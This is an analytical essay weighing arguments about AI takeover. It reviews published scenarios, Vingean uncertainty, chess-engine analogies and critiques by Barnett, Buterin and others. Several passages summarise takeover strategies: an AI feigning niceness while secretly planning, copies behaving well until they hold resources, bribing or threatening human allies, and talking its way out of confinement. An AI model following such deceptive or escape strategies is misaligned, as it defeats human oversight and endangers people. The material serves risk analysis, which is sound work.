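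One defence of RAND from readers of the Observatory's reply was that the team had deliberately limited the study to extinction and wasn't trying to reassure anybody about lesser disasters. That is fair, but it leaves open the question of AI takeover. At an earlier panel of RAND's experts, reported in The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, two speakers doubted that AI was an irreversible threat, while two others thought it did threaten humanity's future and noted that extinction isn't the only catastrophe it could cause.

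The limit also matters for extinction itself. The difficulties RAND describes mostly concern an AI that has to kill the remaining people while society collapses around it. An AI that first took lasting control would avoid many of them, if it still had any reason to keep killing. For example, it could wait out communities that had isolated themselves from a pandemic.

Another reader said that the critics should have started by offering a strategy that an AI could use, since even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools. The critics don't need an example to claim that three technologies aren't the only ones. But the Observatory ended by saying that AI "may well cause human extinction", and to support that claim it needed to provide either a path or some other reason to think one exists.

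### The scenarios proponents have published

Proponents have published many scenarios. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a 2025 philosophy paper, sorts them into two broad groups. In one, AI makes weapons of mass destruction easier for people to build and use. In the other, humans lose control of an AI that matches or exceeds their own abilities. Only the second group directly concerns AI takeover. The best-known scenarios were published with quite different claims about what they show.

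The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an influential path to catastrophe in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book, summarizes the path's four phases. First, researchers build an AI that can help to improve itself. The AI then becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its abilities increase rapidly. Next, it secretly makes a long-term plan while pretending to be nice. Finally, it acts openly. Bostrom described the details as illustrations and thought a superintelligence would probably come up with a better plan than any human could.

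In Bostrom's scenario, the AI may have "superpowers" in areas such as hacking, persuasion and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization, so it is hardly surprising that an AI with several of them wins. The scenario is useful for showing what an AI would do with such an advantage, but a doubter will want to know how it got so far ahead without anyone else catching up. Bostrom's answer is that the AI rapidly improves itself in the second phase.

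In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He imagined an AI that could do whatever a person working remotely can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using an existing estimate of both amounts, he calculated that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers to run more copies.

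Most of mukashi's plans ended with people switching the computers off, which is the obvious defence. Karnofsky suggested that the AIs would behave well until they had property of their own, perhaps rented by human allies whom they had paid, deceived or threatened. He compared them to rebels who avoid doomed attacks and wait until they can win together.

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that, for some strange reason, people keep designing AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and argued that in that case the AIs could succeed. This argument is harder to dismiss than a story about a single genius machine, because it holds even if Pinker is right that there is no such thing as an all-round better planner. But it depends heavily on coordination. Any of the several hundred million conspirators could inform on the rest, and companies could set some copies to watch the others. Copies of one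 system might be more loyal to each other than human rebels are, but Karnofsky assumed that they would coordinate, so his argument can't be used to show that they would.

*What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to doubts about Yudkowsky's scenario, also describes a path to catastrophe that doesn't require AI to have extraordinary abilities. In its imagined future, there are a billion robots, and AI runs the military, the media, laboratories and critical infrastructure. It compares present systems to a tiger cub that will soon be big enough to kill its owner. The comparison is a little unfair, because everyone has seen a grown tiger but no one has seen what present AI systems will become. The paper's stronger point is that an AI would need very little ingenuity to take over the rest of the world once people had voluntarily handed over enough of it.

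Yudkowsky and Soares spend the second part of their book on a story in which a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which escapes its makers' control and eventually destroys humanity. They write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the story "isn't a prediction". They add in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events from the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story would have ended much sooner.

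*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others, is closer to a forecast. It follows a fictional company almost month by month to a decision late in 2027. In one ending the company keeps racing and an AI later kills nearly everyone, and in the other it slows down and people survive. The authors presented the main course of events as roughly their best guess, so they can be criticized on dates and details in a way that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot.

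Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* to answer people who hear warnings of extinction and ask "But how?" They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and tell a story for each of five cases, divided by who intends it: no one, a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or an AI. In the story where no one intends it, robots gradually take over work and politics until it is more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels than to grow food. They present these futures as possibilities that people can work to avoid.

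The paper's five categories are exhaustive, as it says, but this follows from how they are defined. One could also sort all future alien invasions by who invited the aliens, and that would be no reason to expect an invasion. The stories are needed to show that a category contains something feasible. Not all of them would pass RAND's test, since only the story in which an AI itself does the killing clearly ends with no survivors. In the story about a company, "most humans die", and in the one about states, automated war kills almost everyone. Only two of the five stories, the one in which an AI does the killing and the one about farmland, involve AIs gaining lasting control, so the paper supports a broad worry about AI better than it supports the claim that an AI could take over.

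### Too much detail or too little

Readers of a detailed story about how AI could cause a catastrophe find some of the details implausible and dismiss the whole thing. If the story leaves the details out, they say that the author has avoided the question.

Critch and Tsimerman's story about an AI with its own goals shows how easily details can distract readers. A robot brings an employee of an AI company a bag of cash and persuades the employee, who also feels slightly threatened, to steal source code. Bribing an employee is one of the oldest ways to steal a secret, and the story doesn't depend on who carries the money, but many readers will smile at the robot. In another of their stories, companies automate most of their own AI research in 2025. That didn't happen, but the story would work just as well with a later date.

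In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it would be easy to find implausible details in any story they told, because the future is uncertain even if every path leads to the same endpoint. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website has separate answers for people who ask why Galvanic is fairly careful and people who ask why it isn't careful enough.

They reply that their argument, which they make in the first part of the book, was never meant to depend on the story. That is consistent, but it will frustrate a doubter who has just worked through the story finding flaws. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run a company, Mechanize, whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. They say they want to engage with these critics but find no standard argument to respond to. A critic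 has no way to win the debate if every story is only an example and every abstract argument refers back to the stories.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that nobody should test whether AI causes extinction unless they are already confident that it doesn't, and that even indirect tests usually require building powerful AI. The paper instead examines theoretical models of one kind of risk, an AI agent whose goals differ from its designers' intentions. It finds that a model has to meet several conditions to be informative about the arguments for this risk, and that each condition makes the model considerably more complicated. Models simple enough to check therefore leave out what matters, much as vague stories do. The paper also raises the possibility that the danger could be real but undetectable with current scientific methods.

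Part of the dilemma goes away once doubters say whether they want an example of a path or an estimate of how likely takeover is. A detailed story can provide an example, but it is a poor guide to likelihood because of the conjunction fallacy. Doubters change the question when they ask for an example and then reject it for being only one example, as do proponents who are asked how likely takeover is and answer with a gripping story.

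It also helps to distinguish a story's essential details from its incidental ones, such as the robot's bag of cash. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticized a detail that is probably essential. He objected that the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. He argued that if an AI can design astonishing new weapons, other AIs should be able to help people detect diseases, secure computers and spot manipulation. He thought that AI would take longer than the scenario allows but left that debate aside, noting that his arguments get stronger the longer these developments take.

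This criticism is much stronger than an objection to an odd detail, because changing the weapon or the year doesn't answer it. Most of the other scenarios make a similar assumption. Bostrom's AI outgrows everyone before they react, Karnofsky's AIs side with one another, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's story no other AI is as smart as Sable. Proponents reply, for example, that attackers may gain more from AI than defenders do, or that the defending AIs might not be loyal. Both sides can argue over these claims about the world without having to predict the AI's moves.

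*AI 2027* faces another version of the dilemma from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who treat AI as a normal technology. They call a risk speculative when it is uncertain whether the true risk is zero, and would give such risks lower priority. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project reject the idea that such risks can be put in a separate category and set aside. A scenario could help settle whether a risk is zero, since a single path that definitely worked would show that it isn't. But if doubters treat each scenario as speculative too, no scenario can move a risk out of the category.

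### What one workable path would prove

Proponents can answer the complaint about improbable details by saying that a story doesn't have to be likely. The probability of takeover is at least the probability that it happens in the way the story describes, and other possible ways add to that probability.

The mathematics is correct, since the total probability can't be lower than the probability of any particular story. But the argument's strength depends on how probable that story is. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of happening, given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of about 11%, which would be alarming. If each step has a 50% chance, the figure is about 0.1%, which is lower than the median superforecaster's 2022 estimate for extinction alone. The argument refutes the claim that the probability is zero, which most informed doubters don't make.

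A path to catastrophe can be "workable" in the sense that an AI with certain abilities and goals could follow it successfully. The existence of such a path doesn't mean that anybody will build that AI or that it will try. Karnofsky's argument is of this kind. Even if he is entirely right, the lower bound on the probability of takeover is the chance that his strange assumption about coordinated, hostile AIs comes true, multiplied by the chance that they then win.

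People usually call a plan workable when they have failed to find a flaw in it, but it may still not work, as Schneier's amateurs learned. If one plan in a hundred would work, and reviewers catch the flaw in 90% of the bad ones, then out of 1,000 plans, 10 would work and 99 of the 990 bad ones would pass review. Only about 9% of the plans that passed would work. That is nine times the rate before review, but a plan that passed would still most likely have a flaw that nobody noticed.

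A proponent can reply that there are a great many possible stories, and that their small probabilities add up. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this when they say that Sable has many options and that the book arbitrarily follows one. How much the other stories add depends on what they have in common. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone builds a superintelligence that tries to take control and that, if so, each tactic has a 20% chance of being able to succeed, independently of the rest. The probability that a hostile superintelligence exists and has a winning tactic is then 2% with one tactic and about 9% with ten. Even with a thousand, it is no more than 10%, because all of the tactics depend on the same superintelligence being built.

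More stories therefore help persuade doubters who accept the shared assumptions and question only whether an AI would find a way to win, but not those who think that nobody will build such an AI or that it won't want control. This may be one reason the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project changed their minds so little over eight weeks of argument. The tactics are also unlikely to be independent. If Buterin is right that defences will improve along with the leading AI, many of the tactics could fail together.

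Doubters can use the same reasoning about survival. If one story in which humanity keeps control has a 10% chance of coming true, the probability of takeover is at most 90%. That hardly matters to someone who puts takeover at 20%, but it matters a lot to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that all paths lead to the same endpoint. They invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story of how everything goes. In their experience, the optimistic stories rely on an AI that is unrealistically powerless or unrealistically easy to align, meaning to give the goals its makers intend. Doubters make the opposite objection to the story of Sable, that its AI is unrealistically powerful or hard to align. A reader who thinks it unfair to judge that story by its least plausible detail ought to judge the optimistic stories just as generously.

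Publishing a path can also lower its probability. Vermeer used RAND's scenarios to recommend reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most dangerous gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. Critch and Tsimerman hope to help people prevent the futures they describe. If that works, the lower bound on the probability of catastrophe that a story supported when it was published no longer holds a few years later. An AI might then look for another route, but we can't estimate from the published story how likely it is to find one.

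## Predicting who wins without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that a superintelligence would find a route to its goals, but they don't claim to know which one. Anyone who makes this kind of forecast has to explain how they can know the outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it.

### From a rejected story to Stockfish

The idea goes back to a rejected story by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In the 1960s he published "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with artificially enhanced intelligence, and then tried a similar story about a human. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's account of the episode. It appeared on Arbital, an online reference work for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI. Vinge concluded that writers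 face this problem whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than their own, and that once such intelligences exist, people will be unable to extrapolate the course of history.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described science fiction writers as running into "an opaque wall across the future". He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and thought that existing models of the world would then be useless. Yet he was confident that such an intelligence would escape if people tried to keep it locked up and use only its advice, as some hoped to do. He asked readers to imagine being shut in their own house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that the prisoner's year is about half a minute for the masters. He had little doubt that within a few such years the prisoner would think of "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom,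 though he didn't say what the advice would be.

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky separated two versions of Vinge's view. The moderate version holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. The extreme version starts from Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. On this view, you must play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move, so the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable". The usual answer, given in LessWrong's *event horizon thesis*, is that someone who knows a superintelligence's goals can predict that it will probably achieve them, without predicting how.

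In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky explained this with a drive to the airport. A friend is driving him through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the turn at any intersection, but he can predict that they will arrive, and he would predict the same if the friend lived on the other side of town. To predict this, he has to believe that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. Arbital later called this uncertainty about the steps but not the outcome "Vingean uncertainty." When Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument on their book's website in 2025, they used Stockfish as the chess example instead of Deep Blue.

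### Copying Deep Blue

You can't predict every move Deep Blue would make, because it plays chess better than you do. If you could, you would be exactly as good as Deep Blue, since you could play the move it would choose at every turn. The people who built it knew that it would try to win, but they couldn't foresee all of its moves either, because they had made a program that played better than they did.

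This argument is sound, but it applies only under certain conditions. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts it to games too complicated for perfect play and to people without the help of a machine, since anyone with a second copy of Deep Blue could run it to get the moves. The argument is about what people can foresee in the time they have. One reader of that page objected that a person could also do the whole computation on paper, which is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Someone who worked through one position a minute would need nearly 70,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its play.

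It also rules out only complete prediction. If you leave your queen where a pawn can take it for free, even a beginner can foresee the engine's reply. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, a set of lecture slides, describes a statistical model that estimates the probability of each move from the player's rating and from how the move's value compares with the alternatives. When one move clearly stands out, it isn't surprising that a player and a computer both choose it, but they are much less likely to agree by chance when many moves are nearly equal. The model relies on a computer's evaluations, which a novice doesn't have, but when one option is plainly best, weaker players can often see it too and so predict what a stronger player will do.

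### Thirty replies and a 99% forecast

Vingean uncertainty can look incoherent. For example, a novice playing a strong engine might judge that each of the engine's 30 legal replies would leave the game even, yet give the engine a 99% chance of winning.

Ignoring draws, let p₁ be the probability that the engine plays the first reply and w₁ the probability that it wins if it does, and so on for the rest. Probability theory requires that:

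P(engine wins) = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p₃₀w₃₀

Because the p's add up to 1, if every w is 0.5, the total is 0.5 no matter how the novice divides the probability among the replies. So the novice can't consistently believe both that each reply gives the engine an even chance and that the engine has a 99% chance overall.

The formula uses the probability that the engine wins *given that it chose* the seventh reply over 29 others. It is a mistake to put in 0.5 because the novice studies the seventh reply and calls the game even. That judgment is based on how the position looks and leaves out the engine's choice, which is also evidence about the position.

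A simplified game shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose each reply either wins or loses the game for the engine. The novice can't tell which replies win, and gives each an independent 50% chance. The engine knows which ones win and picks one of them at random, so it loses only if all 30 replies are losers. The probability of that is 0.5^30, or less than one in a billion. The novice is right to give the seventh reply a 50% chance of winning before the engine moves, but should be almost certain that it wins once the engine has played it.

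The novice should also slightly lower their estimates for the replies the engine passed over. They expected about 15 winners among the 30 replies, and the seventh was one of them. That leaves about 14 among the other 29, so each of those drops to about 48%. Before the move, each reply had one chance in 30 of rising to almost 100% and 29 chances in 30 of falling to 48%, which averages out at the novice's original estimate of 50%.

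The simplified game makes the engine look too strong, because a real position can be so bad that every reply is a poor one. If the novice gives this a 1% chance and is otherwise nearly sure of losing, the forecast that the engine will win drops to about 99%. It should drop further if the engine starts the game with missing pieces. But one choice seldom decides a real game. The engine will make dozens more, each for reasons the novice can't see, so even a position that would be balanced between equal players is bad for the novice.

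Arbital makes the point another way, with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. At each turn, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. You have the same expectations about either opponent's next move, but you expect Deep Blue to crush you and RandomBlue to play badly. In the simplified game, a player who chose among the 30 replies at random would win half the time.

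A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* was less impressed than Yudkowsky that we can predict Kasparov will win without predicting his moves. The commenter argued that anyone can predict that a pinball will end up in the hole without working out its path, and nobody thinks gravity is intelligent. Another commenter replied that if you knew the odds of every bounce, you could calculate where the ball would finish, but knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves wouldn't be enough, because you would also need to know that he is trying to win.

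You should also react differently to surprising moves from Deep Blue and RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a move you thought very unlikely, its random choice is probably a bad one, and you can expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue makes such a move, it has probably found something better than the move you thought best. As *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* points out, such surprises are possible only because you can't work out everything that follows from the rules.

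But this way of interpreting surprises depends on knowing that the opponent is strong. Suppose you are playing chess online and are 90% sure that your opponent is an engine, and otherwise a beginner. An engine gives up its queen for no visible reason in one game in 1,000, say, and a beginner in one game in 20. If your opponent gives up its queen like this, the chance that it is an engine falls to about 15%, and you should expect to win. Similarly, an AI that does something baffling may have a plan that nobody else has thought of, or it may have made a mistake.

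### The record behind the forecast

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which go up and down with a player's results. If your opponent's rating is D points higher than yours, your expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

In the Elo rating system, a player's expected score is the average number of points per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. Between equally rated players, it is 50%. Against an opponent rated 400 points higher, it is 1/11, or about 9%, which could mean nine wins or eighteen draws in 100 games, with the rest lost. Against an opponent rated 800 points higher, it is 1/101, or about 1%. A novice who expects the engine to score 99% is treating it as roughly 800 points stronger.

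The best engines are probably more than 2,000 rating points stronger than a novice, which implies that the novice would score less than one point in 100,000 games. Nobody has played enough such games to check. As *Skill and Prediction and Cheating at Chess* points out, only differences between ratings are meaningful, and engines now mostly play other engines, so the gap between an engine and a person is harder to estimate. But we don't need a precise estimate of the gap to give an engine a 99% chance of beating a novice.

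The formula contains no term for how hard a player's moves are to predict, and confidence in its forecasts comes entirely from past results. According to *Chess and Informatics*, the chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. In 1978 he beat the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 points to 1.5. A novice could not have predicted the moves of either Chess 4.7 or Deep Blue, yet the sensible forecast was that Levy would beat Chess 4.7. Programs started beating grandmasters in 1988.

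Deep Blue beat Kasparov by only 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, the score one would expect from a lead of about 60 Elo points. Kasparov had won their 1996 match without being able to predict all of Deep Blue's moves. Giving Deep Blue a 99% chance of beating him in 1997 would have been badly overconfident, though 99% would have been too low against a novice.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison. He is too weak a player to tell Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster by their moves, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. When he says that Kasparov is better, he is predicting that the game will end in a win for Kasparov. A commenter added that the prediction is believable because Kasparov has beaten ordinary masters before. The commenter also observed that if a thermostat is set to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature without predicting when the heating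 will come on. People can believe this without studying the thermostat's record because they know how thermostats work.

A forecast that a superintelligence will get what it wants can't rest on a record of that kind, because nobody has built a superintelligence. Nor does anyone understand today's AI systems as well as they understand a thermostat. Proponents have to argue from what intelligence has achieved elsewhere, and whether such an argument carries over from chess is a separate question. Forecasts of whole outcomes can at least be compared with results for existing AI systems. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) examines agents that estimate the probability that an agent built on the same model will complete a task, such as fixing a bug through a long series of edits and test runs. The estimates were too confident, so skipping the steps and forecasting only the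 result doesn't by itself make a forecast reliable.

People also know what a chess engine is trying to do, whereas they may not know a superintelligence's goals. Arbital replies that knowing the goals isn't always necessary. Someone who found an alien machine full of well-placed pipes and superconducting cables could tell that its makers were highly intelligent, and that the cables carried power, without knowing what the power was for. This supports some forecasts about means, such as that a capable agent will gather energy, but it doesn't show that the agent will beat everyone else who wants the same energy.

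### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the Deep Blue argument into a proof by contradiction. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reasoned as follows:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
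4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The third step of the proof needs "predict" to mean foreseeing every decision by one's own reasoning. If a superintelligence truthfully announced its plans, people could predict its decisions without being any smarter. Some of its decisions would also be predictable because they are obvious, as a beginner can predict that a chess engine will take an undefended queen. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of similar results, lists the paper as "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent", a longer title that states the proof's scope accurately.

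Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make statistical predictions better than chance, and that they can often predict overall behaviour without predicting the intermediate steps, just as they predict physical processes without following each atom. But he also concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. Completely safe AI may well be impossible, but his proof doesn't establish this, because you can know something about all of an agent's actions without predicting any one of them. In chess, a bishop moves only diagonally, so one that starts on a light square will never stand on a dark one, even if the strongest engine is moving it.

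Yampolskiy himself collects examples of such limits. The physicist Michael Nielsen answered Vinge that people could at least use the laws of physics to exclude some futures. Chemists know enough chemistry to say that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. A weaker argument is that the absence of visible aliens would be even harder to explain if anyone could travel faster than light, so it is slight evidence that even the most capable agents can't.

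People who distrust such limits reply that people in the tenth century couldn't have correctly said what would be impossible in the twentieth, and ask why ours should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. They also note that human psychology is far less well understood than chemistry, and that people have often found surprising ways to exploit it. Both replies have some force, and they suggest trusting a limit from chemistry more than a claim that nobody could talk a guard into opening a door.

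In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind give exact definitions of partial and full predictability. They assume that an AI chooses whatever its internal model of the world implies will work best, and that this model is accurate about the effects of its decisions in the setting where people have observed it. The AI is *weakly predictable* in a new setting if observers can rule out at least one decision, because every internal model that fits the observations makes some alternative better. It is *strongly predictable* if they can rule out every decision but one. To be sure that an AI won't make a dangerous decision, observers need only rule out that decision.

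Sometimes observers can't rule out any of the AI's possible choices. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI has learned exactly how well two treatments work. It then has to treat patients who also take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. The AI could have either of two internal models that agree on everything anybody has observed. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first succeeds for 80% and the second for 40%. Observers don't know which model the AI has, so they can't tell which treatment it will choose.

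This AI is only choosing between two treatments, so it doesn't need to be smarter than its observers. They fail to predict its choice because they lack information about its model, which is a different problem from the one in Yampolskiy's proof. The researchers found that observers can generally rule out more when the conditions of the new setting were already common in the old one. A takeover attempt would presumably happen in conditions unlike those in the AI's tests, so a good record in tests might rule out very little.

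### Why the engine can't upset the table

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, called an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain if people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds and can't set sharp limits on what it can do there. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board. In the wider world it is easily containable, because the novice knows that the program won't reach out and knock the board over.

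A novice who hasn't foreseen any of a normal chess program's moves can still know that the program can't touch the table. It takes in chess positions and outputs moves. It has no hand, and being better at chess wouldn't give it one. Connecting the same program to a robot arm would change that limit. At a tournament in Moscow in 2022, a chess-playing robot gripped a seven-year-old opponent's finger and broke it. This was an accident, not part of a strategy, but it was possible only because the machine had an arm.

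In a very simple game, people can contain even a perfect player. At noughts and crosses, for example, nobody can beat someone who knows the basic strategy. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only within the game. A machine that could use its own circuits as a radio transmitter, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player would have options beyond the nine squares. His example is far-fetched, but computer security researchers have made ordinary computers leak data by radio, using components that weren't designed as transmitters. Anyone relying on such a limit has to know everything the machine can affect, including by using its parts in ways its designers didn't intend.

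An agent can also be uncontainable without being smarter than people overall, because it may search possibilities that humans handle badly. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about AI systems doing surprising things are examples of this. So when an AI finds a strategy that nobody expected, it isn't necessarily a better planner than people in general.

Yudkowsky calls an agent *strongly* uncontainable if it can win by means that people wouldn't recognize as a solution even if they saw them in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house could have understood a plan to run river water over its surfaces. They wouldn't have known from an unexplained sketch of an air conditioner that it would work, because they lacked the physics. The hidden paths discussed earlier were ones people would fail to find, but a strongly uncontainable AI might have a path that people would reject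 even if they were shown it. In that case, mukashi's judgment that a plan wasn't feasible would be no guide. But a sketch of a machine that didn't work would have looked just as strange to someone in the eleventh century.

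## Whether the comparison with chess holds outside games

*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* describes how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute planned to make its case to the public and to governments. In 2024, a commenter on the post asked Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, why he didn't accept the Stockfish example. Barnett replied that the argument was "dramatically underspecified". He asked why creating an AGI would mean playing a zero-sum game against it, why there would be only two players, whether the AGI would want to win, and what winning would mean.

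A forecast that Stockfish will beat a novice depends on much more than Stockfish's skill. It is safe because all of these hold:

1. Stockfish's makers designed it to win.
2. There are exactly two sides.
3. Whatever one side gains, the other loses.
4. The rules define a win.
5. The two sides start with equal forces.
6. The stronger side can win from the starting position.
7. A long record of results supports the forecast.

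Using the chess reply to forecast a takeover requires every item on this list, or a substitute for any that is missing. Most of the items are unnecessary if the reply is used only to undercut the no-path argument.

### Who is playing, and for what

Stockfish chooses its moves only for their effect on the result. Barnett pointed out that an AGI might not be an agent at all, or might not want this kind of outcome. Proponents answer that companies are trying to build AIs that can carry out long projects without supervision, and that a system that does this well has to pursue goals and get around obstacles. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach once you've been switched off. An AI could therefore have a reason to take control without valuing control for its own sake.

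An AI may not look far enough ahead to act on what would be useful to it. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, give an example from GPT-3, an early language model that learned to predict the next word of a text. Once a text has repeated "blah" about ten times, the next word is very easy to predict. A system optimizing its total score over a whole page would accept a few bad guesses at the start and then write "blah" to the end. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training scored each word separately.

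The example is sound, but companies now also train agents on whole tasks, where giving something up early for a later reward is often the right choice. AIs that plan ahead within a task therefore look more likely than they did when Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022. Wanting to finish a task is still very different from wanting lasting control over humanity's future.

Barnett also objected to treating all humans as one player and all AIs as another. Proponents can reply that this overstates the humans' strength, since humans quarrel with each other and might help an AI for money. When Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and many thousands of local allies. Even if humans were perfectly united, they might still lose. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* includes a bet that AlphaZero would beat all the world's grandmasters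 if they spent a day discussing each move. Nobody has tried this, but in 1999 Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet, in a game he found very hard.

The chess comparison puts all the AIs on one side, which is much harder for its proponents to justify. A novice who can ask a second copy of Stockfish for every move should score about 50% against Stockfish. Barak and Edelman think the contest that matters is between AIs with long-term goals and humans who have other AIs to help them. They note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Nobody seems to have held a major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would now contribute nothing. Such a human would still be an even match for an engine playing alone, as long as their own engine is trying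 to win for them.

Proponents therefore have to argue that the helpful AIs would be disloyal, or weaker than the hostile one. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' Resources for Chapter 6*, which accompanies a chapter called "We'd Lose", calls trying to counter or keep up with superintelligent AIs a "dicey affair". Barak and Edelman are more hopeful, partly because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. People could check some of their helpers' advice this way, but they would have to take the rest on trust if it had no explanation short enough to follow. Barak and Edelman themselves describe a chess engine giving up its queen when the only explanation is an enormous tree of moves and replies.

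Chess is zero-sum, but proponents say the comparison can hold even if dealings between people and an AI are not. People and an AI could gain a lot from trade and still want some of the same land, energy and computers. People could also build a rival AI, which would give the first one a reason to restrain them.

A simple bargaining calculation shows how a partial conflict might lead to a deal. Suppose that an AI has a 99% chance of winning a fight for control of everything, and that it would lose 5% of the total by fighting, whatever the outcome. A fight is worth 94% to the AI, so it will prefer any deal that gives it more. Humans could expect at most 1% from a fight, so they would also be better off with a deal, and could hold out for almost 6%. If the AI had only an even chance of winning, humans could hold out for almost 55%.

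Barnett is right, then, that conflicting interests don't have to end in war. But the terms of a peace deal depend on who would have won the war, and a deal that leaves humans with 6% may amount to a takeover without violence. The calculation also assumes that both sides would keep the deal, which is a lot to assume if one of them is growing stronger and could demand a new one next year.

In chess, checkmate ends the game. Barnett asked whether an AGI "wins" when it has more resources than people or when it has killed them all, which are very different outcomes for people. Proponents can reply that they don't have to choose, because counting more outcomes as losing makes the prediction that humans will lose more likely to be true. They are right, but it also makes the prediction less alarming, since many people already live alongside companies that have far more resources than they do.

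By definition, a takeover must also last and happen against human wishes. Barnett himself expects the main risks to come long after people have gradually handed control to AIs and many have stopped working. Such a handover might have no moment at which anyone lost, and people might disagree for decades about whether they had wanted it.

### Forces, position and record

An AI would start without an army or legal rights, so it would resemble a chess engine playing with some of its pieces missing.

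Whether an AI could take over may depend on its starting position and on how many mistakes people make. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, Stockfish can't force a win from the starting position and wins because its opponents make mistakes. Similarly, there might be a way for people to keep control against any opponent, and they might still lose by failing to follow it. On the other hand, an AI that starts far enough behind may need more mistakes than people will make. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among three questions that the book doesn't settle.

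Forecasters have no record of superintelligences to go by, so they would need a good theory. One of Barnett's critics gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. You can't predict when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is one in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion. Barnett accepted that some endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way, as when chemists have strong reasons to expect a reaction to settle into a particular state. But he had seen no comparable reason to expect one particular state of the world after AGI, however people developed it, let alone one in which everybody is dead.

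Someone else gave the example of Leonardo da Vinci, who saw that birds fly and guessed that people would too, without knowing what an aircraft would look like. Barnett agreed that this sort of reasoning can show that superintelligence is possible and might be dangerous. He objected to people who say that doom is more than 80% likely this century unless the world pauses AI development. Leonardo was right that human flight was possible, but that wouldn't have helped him estimate the probability of it happening by 1600.

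Another participant argued that people who are confident of a takeover should be able to name some things their view makes likely beforehand, even if they can't describe the takeover itself. Similarly, a climate scientist who forecasts the year 2100 can't predict next week's weather, but should have something to say about 2040 and 2070.

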